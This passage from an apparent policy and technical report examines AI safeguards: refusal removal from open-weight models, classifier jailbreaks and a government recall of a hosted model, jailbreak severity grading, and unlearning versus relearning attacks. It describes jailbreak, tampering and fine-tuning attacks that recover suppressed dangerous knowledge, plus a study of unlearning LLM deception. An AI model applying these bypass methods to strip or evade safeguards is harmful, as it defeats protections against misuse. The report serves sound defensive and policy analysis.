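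The evidence suggests that refusals can be removed without wrecking a model's general ability. This matters to regulators because the danger of a stripped model depends on the skills it keeps. According to *Fool's Gold*, GRP-Obliteration preserves the model's usefulness, and Mills reports that abliterated models can still follow instructions and use tools. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand tampering, scores each altered model both on harmful answers and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A regulator applying a capability threshold would still need the stripped model's score on the dangerous task itself, because a general test is only a rough guide to it.

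People can also weaken refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets has degraded safety training. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could therefore make it refuse less without intending to or testing for it.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, so far with little success. *TamperBench* found that current defences built into safety training mostly failed under systematic attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two representative defences, TAR and SEAM, which earlier work had beaten with simple variations on fine-tuning. It adds that attackers can also edit a model's weights or internal signals without any fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) holds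 that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work burdensome.

Only one person has to do that work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. There is also a commercial market. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the startup Abliteration launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026. The Chinese lab Z.ai had released the original that month. According to Mills, a subscription costs $20 a month.

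Once someone publishes a copy of a popular open-weight model with its safeguards removed, everybody else can recover the suppressed capabilities with almost no effort, and a regulator might as well assess that model as if it had never had refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users won't have the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the main concern. This is less reassuring when people without that skill can download or rent a ready-made version.

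### Safeguards outside the weights

Developers who keep their weights private can add protection that doesn't depend on the model's own behaviour. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a well-documented example. Anthropic built classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier detects such a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

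In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. The testers did not try to get around the classifiers, so the result covers only normal use. Anthropic said that the same underlying model, without those classifiers, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. A rule that counted only normal use would have put Fable 5 at or near zero on those tasks.

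A classifier has to draw a line between requests that often look alike. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, offer attackers much more than they offer defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), are part of the daily work of security professionals but could do serious harm.
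- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests, but deliberately made them cautious enough that they also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as a safety margin. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only material that is probably harmless, but the classifiers also block a lot of honest work. If real attackers account for far fewer than 1 in 20 sessions, as seems likely, most of the people whose requests the classifiers diverted had done nothing wrong.

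Classifiers fail when someone finds wording they don't detect. Some jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Before launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 in a bug bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester tried single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out. It aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch people before they use one at scale. To help with this, it keeps data on all use of its most powerful models for 30 days.

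Account checks screen the user instead of the request. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to organisations it has vetted. People try to get past such checks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes covert accounts that used American proxies to avoid identification and regional blocks. Anthropic caught this group, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it also blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance. These are only the cases Anthropic detected, so we can't tell from them how many it missed.

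A user can't restore a switched-off feature by prompting the model, because the operator's computers control it. But the user can sometimes do the missing step by hand, for example by copying code the model writes and running it on their own computer.

None of these protections survives a release of the weights. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model but can't make anyone run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that open-weight models need a different margin of safety, and notes that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to them. If the weights are stolen, the developer may not know that the protections are gone.

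While the developer still hosts the model, though, it can repair a safeguard for every user at once. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such repair. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier, which is a smaller model separate from Fable 5. In testing, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Ordinary questions about laboratory results now get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

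Some safeguards of this kind are hidden from users. Willison (2026), in a blog post, quotes Anthropic on further limits that apply when customers use Fable 5 to develop competing models. The system makes Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or applying small trained additions to the weights, without switching to another model or telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but the method matters for anyone who tests models through ordinary customer access. Testers can allow for a refusal because they can see it, but they may mistake the effect of a hidden limit for a lack of capability.

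### The Fable 5 recall

Descriptions of Fable 5 differed over whether it had dangerous abilities at all. Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced that Fable 5 "makes Mythos-level capabilities available to all customers", with strong safeguards. Anthropic has described it both ways. In June it wrote that Fable 5 provided no unique offensive cybersecurity capabilities because of its safeguards. In August it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, though classifiers blocked such requests. The June statement describes the whole system, while the August one describes the model behind it. This ambiguity caused a practical problem within days of the launch.

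On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos models through the programme, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved the release.

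Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

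The official reason was the risk of diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't say which military uses he had in mind.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official accuses Anthropic of failing to take the government's concerns seriously. The administration said the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier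 AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

How much the decision depended on Amazon is also disputed. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* relays reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the research. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision wasn't based on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

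Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was too minor to justify a recall. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the bypass had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also argued that nobody could release a new advanced model if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

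Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders also supported it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop also judged, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, that the abilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge. No published evidence supports the administration's claim that the workaround opened the model's full abilities. Even so, Anthropic's comparison only shows what this one bypass produced, not what a better one would have produced, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal bypass.

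The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but left Fable 5 restricted. He also kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

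In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to see why the recall was necessary. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

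### What the government counted

The order makes most sense if officials were counting the capability behind the safeguard. They restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although the reported bypass concerned only Fable 5. If older models could produce everything the bypass had, the output itself can't have been much of a threat. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks would soon reach the model's more dangerous abilities. The bypass mattered to them as evidence that the safeguard was weak, which was a concern because of the capability behind it.

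Yet the remedy left that capability in place. Anthropic reported a new classifier and no change to the underlying model, and Mythos 5 returned with its cybersecurity safeguards still lifted. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, which suggests that he was judging them with their safeguards in place. In effect, the government stepped in because of the hidden capability and decided when to stop based on the quality of the safeguards. Under the EU's code of practice, capability also comes first and safeguards second, but the code sets out this order in advance.

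The partial release on 26 June adds who gets access as another factor. For four days the less protected Mythos 5 was available while the more protected Fable 5 wasn't, presumably because Mythos 5 went to a short list of known organisations and Fable 5 was open to anyone. Wingrove and Metz took this as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology widely available, even with limits on it.

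This case is probably a weak precedent. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and distrust may explain part of what happened. The government acted through a private letter, with no published standard and, as Kessler confirmed, no review by other agencies. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June to ask what principled distinctions, if any, it was drawing among advanced models. Developers can learn from the case that a hidden capability can trigger controls, but not how large the capability must be or how strong a safeguard would be enough.

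The legal basis was also uncertain, because export law may treat a model differently from a system built on it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that handing over a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology under US export law, but that answering a foreign user's prompt probably doesn't, because the user never sees the weights. If that is right, the law covers theft and publication of the model much better than it covers the hosted access that worried officials here. Export rules have had to deal with hidden functions before, notably in encryption products, but they don't fit hosted AI well.

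The outcome also depended on Anthropic hosting the model itself. If it had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, it couldn't have withdrawn the model three days later or added a better classifier by the end of the month. The government would then have had no comparable remedy for what Amazon found.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the dispute was about how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no shared scale for this. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft grades a jailbreak on four criteria:

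| Criterion | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The output significantly speeds up experts as well as novices |
| Breadth | How many different targets or attack types the technique works on | One technique works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It works at the first or second attempt |
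| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public |

The scores are added to give a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would presumably be rated level 0, although the government had treated the same finding as grounds for a recall.

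The scale is useful for deciding how fast to repair a safeguard, and its measures of breadth and discoverability capture things that a count of successful jailbreaks would miss. But it rates only a jailbreak that someone has found and doesn't estimate what the next one might let users do. Officials concerned about what the model can do without its safeguards therefore still need separate capability tests with the safeguards off.

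Another problem with using the scale for a capability threshold is that it measures the gain over existing tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This makes sense for judging a single jailbreak, but in a threshold it would mean that a dangerous ability stopped counting once enough models had it, even if it could still do as much harm.

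Grading a jailbreak also depends on hearing about it. Anthropic now accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone. It doesn't pay for reports or require a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish their findings once they agree the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* welcomes this but criticises the programme for leaving out jailbreaks related to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most other labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely, so outsiders who find a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards may have no formal way to get it fixed.

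## Unlearning and how models relearn

Users can remove refusals and filters once a model's weights are released, so a developer who plans to release them may try unlearning instead. Most methods so far have only hidden the knowledge they were meant to erase. A little further training brings it back, which researchers call relearning. A few recent methods resist relearning much better, at least under the attacks their designers tried.

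### How a developer makes a model forget

The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous biology, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as encyclopaedia articles. Both can be small. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages in the forget set and up to 1,600 in the retain set, none longer than 512 tokens.

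Training then adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the developer's target. In ordinary training the loss is the prediction error. For each token it equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. A method called gradient difference reverses the aim on the forget set:

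$$\mathcal{L}_{GD}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the average prediction error on the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the same for the retain set. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while keeping it good at the retain set. The developer chooses $\lambda$. If it is too small, the model loses general ability, and if it is too large, the model forgets little. Setting it to zero gives plain gradient ascent, which Ren and colleagues describe as very sensitive to its settings and liable to make the model less useful.

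The loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making predictions on the forget set worse. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used gradient difference to make a small bilingual model forget Korean. The model's error on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 35, although guessing evenly across its whole vocabulary would give an error of only about 12.4. Training kept suppressing the correct Korean tokens long after the model had become useless for Korean.

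Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. RMU pushes these lists towards a random direction when the text comes from the forget set, and holds them in place otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

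$D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over their passages $x$, and $t$ runs over the tokens in a passage. $h_\theta(t)$ is the internal state for token $t$ at a chosen layer of the model in training, and $h_0(t)$ is that state in the original model. $u$ is the fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far along $u$ the states should go, and $\lambda$ again sets the balance. The double bars mean the distance between two lists of numbers.

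When someone asks an RMU model about a dangerous virus, the model's later layers receive something close to noise. But Che and colleagues adjusted only three of their model's 32 layers when they applied RMU, so whatever the other layers had stored about viruses did not change.

### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and used eight unlearning methods to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight snapshots from each method during training and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

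They attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks used only prompts. One of these added a handwritten preface that presented the questions as an expert-checked answer key, and others searched automatically for strings of text that raised the score. The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its internal signals, one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least, and three fine-tuned it, one of them on unrelated encyclopaedia text.

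The score was accuracy on the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. The table below covers RMU and three other methods. ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, pushes the model's internal states on forget-set text away from their original directions. TAR (tamper attack resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to teach the model to withstand them. Fluency is the score, from 0 to 1, on a test of long written answers.

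| Model | By default | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

If a regulator had set the pass mark at 0.40 and tested only with prompts, all eight methods would have passed, including the four that the table leaves out. After tampering, seven would have failed, with scores from 0.57 to 0.71. One of the seven, ELM, returned to the level of the original model.

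TAR is the exception because it resisted tampering, but the resulting model often struggled to write coherent text, so no developer could sell it and few attackers would want it. Gradient difference did similar damage, with a fluency score of 0.13, and tampering still raised its score on the unlearned material to 0.67.

The tampering took very little work. A single training step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Some of the other fine-tuning attacks in the paper's appendix used up to 50 steps, more than the 16 the paper reports, but the single-step result makes this discrepancy unimportant. Automated searches for prompts took much more work, and some ran the model thousands of times.

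Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private set of prompt attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute on 60. These results may not generalise, because all the models came from one original and success on WMDP was a poor guide to success on the institute's own biology evaluation. Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model recognises the right answer, which is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work.

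A model's score on prompt tests depends heavily on the prompts. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) put Hindi filler text before each question and raised an ELM model's score from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 66.5%. Che and colleagues' five prompt attacks had raised ELM's score only to 38%, though they used a different original model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a tester who hadn't thought of using Hindi could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

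None of the prompts Jang and colleagues tried had much effect on RMU, and they describe its removal of knowledge as robust. They also trained small classifiers to read the right answers from the model's internal states, but recovered nothing useful. Yet tampering brought RMU to 0.57 in the larger comparison. RMU probably scrambles the signals passing through the model and leaves most of the stored facts intact, so the classifiers have nothing to read until fine-tuning unscrambles the signals.

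### Recovering facts the attacker never supplied

Someone could object that fine-tuning on biology papers simply teaches the model the answers again. In 2024, Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They began with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A model has truly lost the answer if its weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation, had the other year been correct. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between them is zero:

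$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Nobody can directly measure whether unlearning has removed information from a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger looked for evidence that the information had survived. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the tested answers, so any the model recovered must already have been in the weights.

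For facts the model had learned in its original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. This held for gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers. The ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because it counts lucky guesses. But if the original model scored 65%, a model that only guessed would get a ratio of 38%, far below 88%. Deeb and Roger also checked that the fine-tuning wasn't giving the answers away. A model that had never seen their invented birthdays was fine-tuned on some of them and scored only 31.2% on the rest, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

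More aggressive unlearning did little to prevent relearning. In one test, RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered most of the historical dates. Damage to a model's general ability therefore doesn't show that the target knowledge is gone.

Unlearning worked better on the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly beforehand. For two of the three methods, the ratio stayed below 35%, which is probably not much better than guessing. A developer that demonstrates unlearning on recently added facts may therefore get a much better result than it would for knowledge from the original training, where dangerous knowledge usually comes from.

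The experiment can show that knowledge survived, but a failed recovery doesn't prove that it was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might not recover the rest. The experiment also requires facts that are independent of one another, so Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it doesn't suit skills such as coding, where practice on one task helps with the next. This is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where thresholds usually concern what a model can do rather than which facts it can reproduce.

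### Why relearning is quick

Lee and colleagues tested whether unlearning would last in the ideal case, where the model's outputs match those of a model that never saw the unwanted material. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

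When both models were later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which had copied the same outputs but started from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had behaved alike before this training, so the difference lay in their weights, and no test of their answers would have revealed it. The results were the same for multiplication and division.

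Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation for why the old weights give such an advantage, even to an attacker who trains on other facts. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, they argue that unlearning mostly damages representations that harmful and harmless tasks share. For example, training can make "Paris" less likely in "The capital of France is Paris" by weakening the fact itself, the model's representation of "capital", or its prediction that an answer follows "is". In a model with about 1 billion parameters, the weight changes that unlearned this sentence affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. They affected the same fact much less in other languages, at 54% for German, 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese. Unlearning in English alone could thus damage harmless knowledge while leaving the dangerous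 fact available to anyone who asks in Portuguese.

On this account, an attacker doesn't need to train the model on the forgotten facts to recover them. Any text on a related subject uses the damaged concepts, so training on it repairs them and makes the hidden facts usable again. This fits the result in the tests by Che and colleagues, where a single training step on harmless biology papers restored so much of the suppressed capability.

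Sondej and Yang support the argument with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. They recorded when the error on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. The attack reversed only the unlearning achieved after that point. They found the 0.1% figure by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models. Such a low threshold would still help explain Deeb and Roger's poor results in 2024, when they allowed retain accuracy to fall by up to 5%.

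Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe the same weakness mathematically. They used principal components analysis to find the directions along which a model's internal states vary most from text to text. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and these carry patterns that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. With some simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction $k$ is roughly

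$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-a \sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount of variation along that direction, $T$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $a$ is a positive constant. Suppose $a\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant direction. Ten steps then reverse 99% of the change. For a minor direction with a hundredth of the variation, ten steps reverse only 5%, and it takes 1,000 steps to reach 99%. The formula treats the model's response to training as linear, so it is better as an explanation than as a way to predict the cost of a real attack.

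### Methods that resist relearning

If the trouble comes from damaging what many texts share, a developer could try to leave the shared parts alone. Sondej and Yang's method, called collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), does this in four steps:

1. Run the forget-set text through the model and record the signals that enter each of its MLP blocks (the parts of a layer thought to store most facts), along with the correction signals that training sends back.
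2. Find the directions that are common across these texts, on the assumption that they are too general to be part of any one dangerous fact.
3. Remove those directions from both sets of signals, and compute the weight changes from what remains.
4. Stop as soon as the error on ordinary Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

They paired this with a loss called MLP breaking, which makes the outputs of the MLP blocks on forget-set text unrelated to the original outputs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combination lowered the WMDP biology score measured after a fine-tuning attack 80 times as much as the best earlier method did, and the cybersecurity score 30 times as much. These multiples are so large partly because the earlier methods lowered the scores so little.

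Xiao and colleagues give plainer figures because they tested CIR alongside their own method, minor component unlearning. Their method removes the dominant directions from the model's internal states before computing the loss, so that unlearning acts on directions an attacker can't easily restore. They followed Deeb and Roger's attack design, fine-tuning the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the rest. The table's scores are percentages, and the last column shows the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after the model had unlearned biology.

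| Method | Biology before attack | Biology after attack | Cybersecurity before attack | Cybersecurity after attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP breaking with minor components | 29.1 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.3 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 64.8 |
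| MLP breaking with both | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.5 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Minor component unlearning barely helped by itself, but added to CIR it lowered biology accuracy after the attack to 26.4%, about the level of guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Xiao and colleagues also found that it reduced relearning in two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

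Accuracy on cybersecurity stayed somewhat above chance, which may be partly due to a flaw in the questions. Sondej and Yang examined the cybersecurity questions on which the attack had raised accuracy and found that the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions. A model can learn to choose the longest option without knowing any cybersecurity.

These are the best results so far for unlearning a finished model with little compute, and they weaken the claim that a few training steps can always undo unlearning. But the attacks were narrow. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and has restored unlearned knowledge in other models. Sondej and Yang's attacker trained only on facts other than the tested ones. This is the right way to find out whether knowledge survived,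 but real attackers can also train on papers about the subject they want.

The tests were also small. Sondej and Yang's final tests covered 112 biology facts and 165 cybersecurity facts, and the scores after the attack came from about a fifth of those. They estimate that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more. The obstacle is the forget set, which experts would have to write and which would itself be a catalogue of dangerous knowledge. Computing power would be manageable. At under three seconds of chip time per fact, a million facts would take about five weeks on a single chip, if the time grew in proportion. The method also assumes that whatever is common across texts is harmless. Sondej and Yang point out that this suits isolated facts better than general tendencies such as deceptiveness.

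Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied a tendency to deceive in two models with 32 billion parameters. The models often affirmed something false when their instructions pressured them to please the user or hide a fact. Unlearning cut this from more than half of the test cases to under 3%, but ten fine-tuning steps could restore most of it. The same ten steps produced far less deception on questions where the original model had been honest, which suggests that they revived an old behaviour rather than simply teaching a new one.

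Tang and Khanna then simulated the attack during training, much as TAR does. The hardened model withstood the ten-step attack it had trained against. However, it became worse at using the legitimate instructions in its prompt, and each training step took ten times as much computation. Defences of this kind can also fail when the attacker changes the settings. Deeb and Roger defeated one, RepNoise, by trying a wide range of learning rates and training lengths.

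Lee and colleagues went further and discarded the old weights. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then trained a new model on its outputs, a process called distillation. Those outputs no longer show the unwanted knowledge, so the new model has little chance to copy it. In their small experiments, some of the new models learned the material almost as slowly as models that had never seen it.

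Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha \beta N$$

Here $\theta_u$ is the weights of the unlearned model, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to overwrite. The damaged model $\theta'$ then learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden capabilities, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. If the same proportion held for a model trained with 10^25 operations, removal would take 6 to 8 × 10^24 operations, about a million times as many as the 6 × 10^18 in the fine-tuning run described earlier.

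Those results come from models with 100 to 300 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion, Lee and colleagues could overwrite only a quarter of the weights' values. That cut general knowledge from 55% to 49%, and the balance between resistance and general ability was no better than with other methods. Overwriting 60%, as they had in one of the smaller models, reduced its general knowledge score to chance, even after repair. They attribute this to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train the original. That explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. A large developer could afford far more repair training. All their attacks were forms of fine-tuning, so it is also unknown how well the repaired models would resist jailbreaks.

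These experiments compared distillation with training a model without the unwanted material, which remains the stronger option for a developer who can plan ahead. Distillation comes close to it in the small models, but uses most of the compute that retraining would. Its main practical advantage is that Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering means checking all of it.

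## Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data before they train a model. Large training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers must use automatic checks that take little computing power. Filtering has withstood tampering better than the unlearning methods researchers have compared it with. But recent estimates put the computing cost of undoing it below $100 for small models, if the attacker already has the missing material.

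### Choosing what to remove

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for a set of language models in two stages. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that someone could misuse. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier then checked the rest, and those it flagged as hazardous were removed. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

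Such a filter makes many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A less strict setting keeps more ordinary science but lets more dangerous text through. For their strictest filter, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two listed terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set.

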